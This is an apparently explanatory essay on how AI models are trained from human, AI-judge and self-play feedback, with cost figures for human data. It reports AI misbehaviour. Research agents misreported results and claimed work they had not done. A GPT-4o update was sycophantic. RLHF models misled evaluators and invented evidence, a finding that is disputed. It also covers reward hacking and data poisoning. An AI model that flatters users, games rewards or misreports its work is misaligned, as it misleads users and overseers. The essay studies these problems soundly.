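Rare values disappear first. In the original distribution, about one number in 22 lies more than two standard deviations from the mean. If the variance shrinks to 37% of the original and the mean stays the same, only about one in a thousand lies that far out. In practice the mean moves too, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over 100 generations. For a language model, the rare values might be obscure facts, minority dialects or unusual ways to solve a problem.

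In the main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that collapse results from discarding the original data, and that accumulating real and synthetic data together prevents it. The Gaussian example supports this. If each new fit uses the original 100 numbers and all the numbers drawn since, the k-th fit multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100k²). The first fit reduces the expected variance by 1% and the tenth by only 0.01%, and it never falls below about 98% of the original, no matter how many fits follow.

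Developers who have kept their original data can therefore avoid model collapse. But this only prevents a loss of accuracy, since the resulting Gaussian is no more accurate than one fitted to the original 100 numbers. The remedy is also harder to apply to self-play that starts with no examples, because the original data is then the pretraining text, which the loop does not use.

### Whether outside information is the remedy

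The limit on closed loops suggests that a stalled model needs something from outside. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding questions from public mathematics collections once self-play had stopped helping. Their software selected questions that looked new compared with the previous round and resembled those the model got wrong, much as adversarial writers look for a model's weaknesses. The average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 53.6 to 55.7.

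The team added only the questions. The model still wrote and checked the solutions itself, so new problems can help even without a new answer key. In the basic loop, however, true answers did not prevent a decline. An outside check can stop a model from learning false answers, but it does not ensure that the problems stay varied or that the model keeps learning from them.

Examples can also widen the range of a setter's questions. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 instructions each and estimated how many distinct kinds each model had produced. Without examples, the most varied model produced an estimated 12.0 kinds. When the prompts drew on a pool of 175 human-written instructions, the estimate reached 29.1, higher than the 20.0 for the pool itself. Yu and colleagues did not test whether training on the more varied instructions produces a better model. They also warn that an attacker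 could plant false data in outside sources, which the loop would then repeat and amplify.

During training, the outside information can come from a tool or a fixed set of rules instead of people. Python in *Absolute Zero* and the rules of Go in AlphaGo Zero were useful because their results did not depend on the model's own evaluation of its answers or moves. Tasks are harder when no tool can check whether an answer is good.

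### Research without an answer key

AI research includes tasks with a fixed score and tasks without one. Agents, models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, have beaten human experts at research tasks with a fixed score, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without such a score by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

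The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, doing all the engineering without help. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas had resembled the researchers' own, but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried to build a tool for detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. After a handful of failed attempts, it argued that there was no signal that could reveal the difference.

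The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. Across 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a paper. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and left more than half their credit unspent. A reliable AI reviewer could in principle provide a reward for training. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewer could distinguish good papers from bad ones or would have rejected any paper.

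The agents showed no significant reward hacking, and even gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But they judged poorly which experiments were worth doing and when to start again.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some team members were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar problems, although that agent spent its credit too fast instead of too slowly.

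Agents did worse on honesty in a larger study, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, most of them at US national laboratories, provided 15 unpublished ideas for follow-up research and the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every idea. Although the agents saw the conditions in advance, none of the 135 papers met all of them. An integrity check failed 114 of the papers, most often because they claimed work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

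A paper failed the check if it missed a single item, so the result does not mean that 114 papers were fraudulent throughout. The grader, GPT-6 Astra, also wrote 15 of the papers and had the best integrity record, with 11 of its papers passing. Supervision within the system may partly explain the difference from Kirgis and colleagues' finding. In their study, subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught every case.

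Lee and colleagues show how people can make open-ended work easier to check without knowing the answer. Scientists stated what a convincing result would have to establish, and a model turned this into a detailed list of questions, which the scientists corrected with 112 edits. A developer could train a model against such a list, but would have to expect the model to try to satisfy the list without doing the research.

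## How reliable human judgement is, and whether AI judges can replace it

When software cannot check an answer, developers have to rely on judgements of quality. People usually set the standard, but they disagree with each other, miss errors, and favour some features that have little to do with quality. A model trained on their judgements can learn to exploit these weaknesses. AI judges are the main alternative, and researchers usually assess them by how often they agree with people.

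### Disagreement and common tastes

The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, but some reflects real differences in what people want. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) asked about 100 people to compare descriptions of homes for sale in Chicago. One participant preferred a description that "gets to the point faster", while another wrote that "more description is better".

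A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot satisfy raters who disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a detailed answer and 40% prefer a short one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the detailed answer's score will be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model writes each kind half the time and the penalty for drifting from it is weak (β = 0.1), the trained model will write the detailed answer 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer a short answer will get one only 2% of the time.

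Raters also have tastes in common. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, studied 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as confidence. The researchers then compared these marks with people's votes, using a measure they call strength:

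strength = κ × relevance.

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait. Cohen's kappa, κ, is 1 if people always choose that answer, 0 if they choose it half the time and −1 if they never do. If the two answers differ on the trait in every pair, a strength of 0.17 means people chose the answer with more of it 58.5% of the time.

Structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16) correlated more strongly with winning than factual correctness (0.11) or confident statements (0.10) did. Answers that admitted uncertainty or limitations did slightly worse than others (−0.05). These correlations don't establish cause, and longer answers may win partly because they are more complete. Gemini's mistakes in judging correctness could also make correctness look less important than it is.

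Experts have these tastes too, but more weakly. In another dataset, MultiPref, the taste for length had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts and 0.37 among non-experts. Two separate sets of expert labels gave nearly the same results for every trait. Collecting more votes will therefore average out individual carelessness, but not a taste that most raters share.

A developer can also cater to such tastes. In April 2025, Chatbot Arena ranked an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the version Meta released. Findeis and colleagues found that the experimental version's answers were almost always longer (a strength of 0.97) and more enthusiastic (0.95) than the released version's. The ranking was therefore a poor guide to the released model.

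Part of the difficulty is that a vote does not include the reason for it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that the student wanted small classes, not a name earlier in the alphabet. The Bradley-Terry model, as developers normally use it, treats all such differences as equally plausible reasons.

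Their remedy is to have a language model identify a few considerations that matter in a field. After each choice, people see what the software has inferred about them, such as a liking for emotional films, and can correct it. In two experiments with about 450 people each, on moral dilemmas and films, these corrections improved the software's predictions of choices it had not seen.

### The GPT-4o update

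People also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how Sharma and colleagues analysed comparisons Anthropic had collected for training and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. Training models to satisfy such preferences sometimes made them less truthful, and researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy.

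In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

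OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results from users.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when user ratings are good.

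OpenAI calls this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI used users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so the A/B test was unlikely to show that the model had learned to please people too much. The expert testers, who judged the model by other standards, came closest to finding the problem.

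Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affects the whole industry and has no easy fix. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the withdrawal, says that no single default personality can suit all 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

### Errors that raters miss

Testers can look for flattery once they know about it. Factual errors are harder to control, because raters cannot penalise an error they don't notice. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the example of an invented citation, which makes an answer look well sourced until someone looks it up. Checking citations is expensive, and developers skip it when they collect preferences.

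Training on approval could therefore teach a model to make its errors harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. People judged each model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning.

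For the stories, the team trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on general votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to do the same for programs. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

Thirty-five paid readers judged the stories. They had three minutes per question and could consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

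| | Stories, task-specific reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of judgements that were wrong before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Share of judgements that were wrong after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

The outputs became hardly any more correct. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. In the first column, the readers did worse than chance at choosing between the two options after training. They reported that the model invented evidence or quoted it selectively. The programs became harder to read but passed the students' own tests more often.

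A later review of the code, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on these results and attributes much of the effect to major bugs. The reward model for the stories was never given the story, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The model being trained was rarely given enough of the story to answer correctly. When the reviewers fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims.

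Chandna and colleagues do not question the general claim that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. The original figures show what can happen when a reward depends almost entirely on plausibility, but they are a poor estimate of how much models trained with ordinary RLHF mislead people.

Wen and colleagues' figures on how people judge programs depend less on the disputed training. Two people's verdicts on a program correlated at 0.63, but a person's verdict correlated with the truth at only 0.49. If people's errors were independent, two people's verdicts would correlate at about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). Assuming the two measurements covered comparable programs, people must often make the same mistakes, probably because they run similar simple tests. A second rater will therefore often confirm the first one's error.

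### Training too hard against a reward model

Even if the human data is unbiased, a language model trained too hard against a reward model can start reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people score the outputs at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its outputs.

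They measured how far the model had moved from its starting point by

d = √KL(p_new ‖ p_start),

where KL is the drift from the starting model that RLHF usually penalises. The gold score, measured from a starting value of zero, closely followed simple formulas. For reinforcement learning, the formula was

gold score = d · (a − b · ln d).

For best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and software keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it was

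gold score = d · (a − b · d).

The team fitted the constants a and b separately for each method. A larger a means faster progress at first, and a larger b means progress fades sooner.

A hypothetical example with a = 0.6 and b = 0.15 shows the effect for best-of-n sampling, where KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.54 |
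| 148 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.49 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that score would choose the last row. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), which is 2 here. With reinforcement learning, it peaks where ln d = a/b − 1.

Larger proxy models trained on more comparisons allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. In these experiments, the usual KL penalty helped no more than stopping earlier would have. It raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model, but not the gold score.

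The gold model in these experiments was a fixed standard that the language model never trained against directly. Real raters can miss errors or approve of flattery, so the quality of answers might start to fall while people's approval is still rising.

### From Constitutional AI to AI preference labels

Developers began using AI judges to reduce the amount of human labelling. Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced an influential method in *Constitutional AI*, which works as follows:

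1. A model that already follows instructions answers requests designed to draw out harmful content.
2. The model criticises each answer against a written principle, such as avoiding help with crime, and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.
3. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and a model judges which one better fits a principle.
4. Developers train a reward model on these judgements and use it for reinforcement learning.

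AI judgements replaced only the human labels about harm. People wrote the principles and still compared answers for helpfulness. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as less harmful than one trained with human harm labels.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI feedback more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one set of models on human preferences and another on preferences generated by a larger language model, then asked people to judge the results. For summaries of online posts, people preferred the model trained on AI feedback to the starting model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human feedback 73% of the time. When they compared the two trained models directly, they were evenly split. In conversations designed to draw out harmful answers, the model trained on AI feedback gave harmless answers 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the one trained on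 human feedback.

These results showed that AI feedback could work as well as human feedback on some tasks. But the summaries were short, and a reader could judge them without specialist knowledge. The people who judged the results may also have shared some of the AI judge's biases, in which case the test would not have revealed those biases.

### Where AI judges agree with people

In the MultiPref data, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo (a 2024 model) compared the same pairs of answers. The table shows how strongly each group's choices were associated with four traits, using Findeis and colleagues' measure.

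| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22–0.23 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10–0.11 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.15–0.16 | 0.16–0.17 | 0.21 |

GPT-4 Turbo showed the same preferences as people, but more strongly. Findeis and colleagues suggest that it may have followed simpler rules of thumb. Replacing human raters with such a judge would slightly increase the bias towards length and move the labels further from the experts' choices.

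Yang, who ran the experiment on descriptions of homes, also tested whether an AI could predict individual participants' choices. Yang gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, some of each participant's choices and the reasons they gave for them, then had it predict the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time on average, and did better than guessing for 79.2% of participants. Yang concludes that such predictions may be useful for preliminary checks but are too inaccurate to replace people.

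The model's bias toward longer descriptions caused some of the errors, but no judge could have avoided all of them. Some participants wrote that two descriptions made no difference to them and still voted confidently for one, and others chose against preferences they had stated earlier. Yang found no clear explanation for 56.1% of the errors. A stronger model might do better, but its maximum accuracy is unknown because nobody asked the participants to make the same choices twice.

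Agreement was better where there was a fact to check. GPT-4o and human checkers both scored how accurately descriptions reported details of the homes. They ranked the writers (a human estate agent and several AI systems) in much the same order on details that had to be exactly right, such as the number of bathrooms, but their rankings differed on details that only had to be roughly right, such as the address.

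An AI judge is least useful where it makes the same mistakes as the model in training, because it then rewards them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier findings that AI judges favour answers from models similar to themselves, longer answers and whichever answer comes first.

Developers can deal with bias from answer order by swapping the order. AI judges' bias towards similar models is harder to correct, but the effect may be small. Findeis and colleagues found some sign that Gemini labelled answers from other Gemini models differently, though not enough to change their main results.

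### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

If developers know how an AI judge's choices differ from people's, they can correct for the difference. In Xia and colleagues' method, only the AI labels a large set of comparisons, while both the AI and people label a small set. The labels on the small set give an estimate of the AI's bias.

In an invented case, AI judges prefer model A to model B in 62% of a large set of comparisons. On a small random sample with both kinds of label, the AI prefers A 60% of the time and people prefer it 52% of the time. The AI therefore overstates the preference for A by about 8 points, and the corrected estimate is

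62 − (60 − 52) = 54%.

This differs from the 52% in the human labels because the AI chose A slightly more often on the large set than on the sample. The sample therefore probably contained a slightly smaller share of comparisons that favoured A, and the correction adjusts for this.

Simply pooling the human labels with the AI labels does not work. With 10,000 AI labels and 500 human labels, the combined average is 61.5%, hardly different from the AI's own figure.

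The correction removes the bias on average, but the gain in precision depends on how often the AI and people agree. The 500 human labels alone give a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the AI disagrees with people on 12% of the sample, the corrected estimate's standard error is about 1.6 points, which would otherwise take nearly 1,000 human labels. If they disagree on 24%, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the AI labels add almost no precision.

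A correct average is not enough for training, because a judge's errors may favour A on medical questions and B on programming questions and cancel out. Xia and colleagues therefore apply the correction to the training error. They use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They calculate the error on all the AI labels, then subtract how much the error on the human-labelled examples changes when AI labels replace the human ones. The correction changes as the model is trained.

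If the human-labelled answers came from a different model than the answers in the large set, Xia and colleagues give more weight to pairs that the large set's model would have been more likely to write. In experiments on sentiment, summaries and short dialogues, their methods did better than simply mixing the labels and came close to training on human labels alone.

This approach treats the human labels as correct. It can remove an AI judge's extra preference for length, but not the preference it shares with people. If raters miss an error that the AI judge catches, the correction will favour the raters' judgement.

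### Votes as a guide for AI agents

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when human votes guide training by AI agents. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Ten agents, each running on a different recent model, had to turn the same pretrained NVIDIA model of about 30 billion parameters into a useful assistant. In the first stage, from 29 September to 5 October 2026, each agent had up to six days, 1,000 hours of processor time and $300 for calls to AI models. The agents chose the data and wrote the training code themselves.

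People then compared the results with each other and with NVIDIA Instruct, the developer's finished version, with its reasoning mode off. Visitors to a website, some at a research conference, asked a question and voted between two anonymous answers. The team accepted 1,291 votes and based its ratings on 795 of them, leaving out conversations that used web search.

The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. The team therefore calculated ratings both with and without an adjustment for style. In the adjusted version, the probability that model A beats model B is

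1/(1 + exp(−[ln 10 · (R_A − R_B)/400 + g · z])),

where R is a model's rating, z describes how the two answers differ in length, lists, headings and bold text, and g contains the weight of each difference, estimated from the votes. Without the last term, this is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. A lead of 100 points means that a model should win 64% of votes when the answers have the same style.

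In the second stage, from 10 to 13 October, each agent received between 213 and 276 comparisons involving its model, along with people's votes on them. It had three more days, 500 hours of processor time and $150 to improve the model. The new models then competed against each other and NVIDIA Instruct in a second round of voting. The table shows three of the models.

| | Stage 1, not adjusted | Stage 1, adjusted for style | Stage 2, not adjusted | Stage 2, adjusted for style |
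|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Instruct | 1,182 | 1,094 | 1,134 | 1,054 |
| Trained by GPT-6 Astra | 1,161 | 1,095 | 1,041 | 1,061 |
| Trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 796 | 887 | 1,053 | 1,019 |

Each rating is relative to the other models in that stage, so only the gaps to NVIDIA Instruct are comparable between stages. After adjustment for style, eight of the ten models narrowed their gap, and the median gain was 28 points. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved most, from 207 points behind to 35 behind, and its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508.

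The agents found real problems in the comparisons, including incomplete answers, needless refusals and repetition. They also noticed what voters liked. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged its model to write more. Another used a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as answer length alone did.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not isolate the effect of the votes, because the agents also had more time and resources. Isolating that effect would require a comparison group of agents with the same extra time and resources but no votes.

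The adjustment for style also affects the result for the best model, which was trained by GPT-6 Astra. This model stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct with the adjustment, but fell from 21 points behind to 93 behind without it. Its median answer length had dropped from 519 tokens to 305 in the second stage. In an extra round of 65 direct comparisons, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 and the Astra-trained model won 18, so people preferred NVIDIA's answers as written, even though the adjusted ratings put the two models level. If the extra length in NVIDIA's answers contained information that people needed, the adjustment hides a real advantage.

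AI judges ranked the first-stage models much as the voters did. The rank correlation with the unadjusted human ratings was 0.95 for WildBench and 0.85 for Arena-Hard, two tests in which an AI judges chat answers, but only 0.10 for the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. However, answer length alone had a correlation of 0.78 with the ratings, so the AI judges may have agreed with people partly because both liked longer answers. In the second stage, the correlation for WildBench was 0.79.

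A model can win more votes and still get worse on other measures. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points on NVIDIA Instruct in the adjusted ratings but did worse on the capability benchmarks, mostly because many of its answers no longer followed the format the scoring software needed. Its score on a test of whether models help with harmful requests, where higher is worse, also rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents' instructions had not mentioned safety, and people voting on answers to ordinary questions would rarely see how a model responds to harmful ones.

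## What human input costs and what it buys

People, AI judges and self-play can all improve a model, so a developer has to decide which to spend money on. The useful measure is value, or how much the model improves for each dollar or hour spent. Prices per example are easier to find, but they can leave out discarded attempts that the developer paid for, and they don't measure how much the model learns. Suppose 1,000 easy sentences at 50 cents each raise accuracy by one point, while 500 harder ones at a dollar each raise it by two. Both sets cost $500, so the harder sentences give twice the improvement per dollar.

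### Prices of the early datasets

Kiela and colleagues obtained prices from the makers of three inference datasets. A validated example cost about $0.50 in SNLI, $0.64 in MultiNLI and closer to $1.00 in Adversarial NLI. SNLI's roughly 20,000 validated examples therefore cost about $10,000, and MultiNLI's roughly 40,000 cost about $26,000.

It is less clear what the dollar paid for in Adversarial NLI, because an "example" could mean any of the 169,265 that workers submitted or only one of the 16,000 or so confirmed errors. In Nie and colleagues' paper, writers took 283 seconds on average to get each confirmed error. They submitted about ten sentences in that time, so each sentence took about 27 seconds. A dollar per sentence would come to over $130 an hour, while a dollar per confirmed error would come to just under $13, which is much more plausible. The dollar therefore probably paid for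 one confirmed error and nine or so other sentences, most of which also went into the training set.

The randomised question-answering study cost about $50,000 and took seven months, including pilot studies. It produced just over 150,000 questions, at about 33 cents each. Kaushik and colleagues paid writers 75 cents for five questions, aiming for about $15 an hour, and added 15 cents for each question that fooled the model.

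A question that fooled the model cost much more than the average. Of the roughly 50,000 questions aimed at BERT, at least 13,590 fooled it. If the team had wanted only those, each would have cost up to 70 cents in writers' pay (55 cents in base pay, including pay for the failed attempts, and the 15-cent bonus), compared with 15 cents for a standard question. The expensive questions were also worse training data for general use, since models trained on them did worse on most tests from other sources.

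### The rising cost of a confirmed failure

If a share e of submissions are confirmed errors, a developer needs 1/e submissions on average to get one. That is about 5.5 submissions at the verified error rate of 18.3% in the first round of Adversarial NLI, and about 12.4 at the second round's 8.1%. The table adds the working time and its cost at an illustrative $15 an hour.

| For each confirmed error | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
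|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 5.5 | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| Apparent errors that people had to check | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Mean working time | 3.3 minutes | 5.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| Cost of that time at $15 an hour | $0.83 | $1.48 | $1.18 |

The number of submissions more than doubled between the first two rounds, but working time rose by only 78%. Writers evidently spent less time on each sentence, perhaps because rewording a failed attempt is quicker than starting on a new passage. Counting submissions therefore exaggerates the rise in labour. The last row understates the rise in cost because Nie and colleagues raised the pay as the rounds got harder. Checking also became less efficient because only about half of the apparent errors passed by the second round.

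The cost can rise much further. In the later study of software assistants for question writers, unaided crowdworkers needed 81 minutes per confirmed error, which would cost about $20 at the same hourly rate. With the best assistant, they needed 11 minutes, or less than $3. Assistants can therefore offset much of the extra cost of attacking a better model.

Kiela and colleagues concede that costs will probably rise from round to round, but argue that adversarial tests may last longer, in which case the extra cost "could turn out to be a bargain". A test that costs twice as much is cheaper per year if it stays useful for more than twice as long. This argument applies only to tests, because training data has to improve the model enough to justify its cost.

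### When the more expensive example is the better purchase

In the 20-round experiment on ten paragraphs, adversarial examples cost about twice as much as standard ones because they took longer to write and check. Wallace and colleagues still consider them more cost-effective, citing their graph of accuracy by round, but whether they are right depends on the budget.

Let S(n) be the accuracy after n rounds of standard data and A(n) the accuracy after n rounds of adversarial data. A budget that pays for n standard rounds pays for only n/2 adversarial ones, so adversarial data is the better purchase when

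A(n/2) > S(n).

After four rounds of each, the model trained on standard data was still ahead. Four adversarial rounds cost as much as eight standard ones, and four more standard rounds are unlikely to have made the model worse. Standard data was therefore probably the better purchase for any budget up to eight standard rounds, or 4,400 sentences. For larger budgets, the better choice depends on how soon standard data stops helping, and in this experiment its gains leveled off early.

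ALBERT, the newer model in that study, scored 69.1% before training on any of the new data. Twenty rounds of standard data added 14.0 points, while 20 rounds of data written against the retrained model added 16.7 points but cost twice as much. Over the whole experiment, standard data added more points per dollar.

But a developer who has already bought 20 standard rounds needs to know what more spending will gain. Doubling the budget and spending it all on adversarial data gained another 2.7 points. Buying 40 rounds of standard data would have been better only if the second 20 had added more than 2.7 points. Nobody collected those rounds, but they probably would have added less, because standard data had nearly stopped helping by round 20.

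Expensive examples are worth buying when adding more of them would improve the model more per dollar than adding cheaper ones. If another 550 standard sentences would add 0.1 points and 550 adversarial ones would add 0.3, the adversarial sentences are the better purchase at twice the price but not at four times. It seems sensible to start with standard examples and switch to adversarial ones when the benefit of adding more standard examples fades.

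Adversarial data looks less attractive for two reasons. Checkers rejected more of it, leaving 63% of the sentences compared with 70% of the standard ones. If "twice as much" refers to the cost per sentence written, each usable adversarial sentence cost about 2.2 times as much as a standard one. A developer who cared about texts other than the ten paragraphs would also have paid double for no measurable improvement.

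### From crowdworkers to experts

Adversarial NLI, the randomised study and the 20-round experiment all used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Amazon announced on 25 August 2026 that it would close the service on 30 September, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Sunsets Crowd-Sourced Work Platform MTurk* (2026). More than 500,000 people had worked there at one point, usually for a few cents a task. A worker organiser quoted in Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* called the platform "in decline" as workers moved to competitors.

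The low prices partly reflected low pay. Kauffman, who relied on Mechanical Turk as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that a few institutions followed fair-pay guidelines but most of the work was underpaid. Wallace and colleagues say they paid more than the US minimum wage, so their prices are a better guide to what such work costs when workers are paid properly.

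AI developers now tend to use specialised suppliers that employ vetted experts, such as Scale AI and Surge AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Mercor, which started as a recruitment company in 2023, supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In February 2026 it was paying more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 contractors, including doctors, lawyers and programmers. Experts earned up to $100 an hour, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Business Insider reporting. Mercor's daily total averages about $50 per contractor, or half an hour at the top rate, so most contractors must work short hours or earn much less than $100 an hour.

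Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that develop large AI models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information, gives these figures. Contractors receive about two-thirds of revenue, which implies they are paid around $2.3 million a day. At that ratio, an expert who earns $100 an hour costs the developer about $150 an hour.

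In November, Mercor's chief executive announced a new investment valuing the company at $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) also claims that more than five million experts in Mercor's network are "getting paid" to train AI models. They cannot all be working regularly, because the contractors' share of the half-year's revenue would be only about $80 each.

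The spending shows that developers expect expert data to be worth the price, but not how much the data improves their models. The money also comes from a few buyers, and Mercor would lose much of its income if they took the work in-house. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March and had not resumed it by July. Mercor forecasts that model developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with the rest coming from AI start-ups and large companies in other industries.

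Experts are hard to justify at these rates for the older task of fooling a model. Linguists in the 2022 contest needed 40 minutes for each success, which would cost $100 at $150 an hour, compared with about $20 for unaided crowdworkers and less than $3 for those with the best assistant. An expert who costs ten times as much has to work ten times as fast, or find errors that a crowdworker could not recognise, such as many medical and legal errors.

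### Paying once for many training signals

Developers once bought large numbers of simple labels. According to 茄子, they now want material closer to professional work, such as legal reasoning, medical analysis and complex programming. For these tasks, an expert can write a hard problem or a rubric (a list of criteria that a good answer must meet).

Engineers can also build a training environment, a simulated workplace where an agent practises a task. Mercor agreed in July to buy Deeptune, a start-up whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Foody writes that the United States alone has more than 800 occupations, each with work that nobody has yet tested AI models on. Companies also have their own procedures and standards, which a general model cannot learn in advance.

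Developers don't seem to publish what they pay for rubrics or environments, but the prizes for Humanity's Last Exam roughly indicate the price of a hard problem. The organisers offered $500,000 and published 2,500 questions, or $200 each, which is 400 times the price of a validated SNLI example. This leaves out the reviewers' time and the value of co-authorship to contributors. Faulty answers raise the effective price. If experts would dispute 18% of all the answers, the rate found in the health-related subset, each undisputed question cost about $244.

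Such prices can still make sense because a model can attempt the same problem many times. If it costs F to write a task and its rubric, the model makes n attempts, and a program or AI judge grades each attempt for c, then

cost per graded attempt = F/n + c.

Suppose an expert who costs $150 an hour spends two hours on the task, the model attempts it 1,000 times, and an AI judge grades each attempt for one cent. Each graded attempt costs 31 cents. If the expert instead spent ten minutes reading each attempt, that would cost $25 per attempt. Foody made the same case in a blog post that Minfin quotes, predicting that people will teach an agent a task once so that it can do it a million times.

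The saving lasts only until the model succeeds every time. If it learns to satisfy the rubric without doing the work, the expert has to rewrite the rubric.

### Human data against computing power

There is little public evidence on whether a dollar spent on expert data improves a model more than a dollar spent on AI feedback or self-play. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries. This doesn't settle the question, because Mercor uses those models to help its staff do their jobs, and the salaries don't include the experts' pay.

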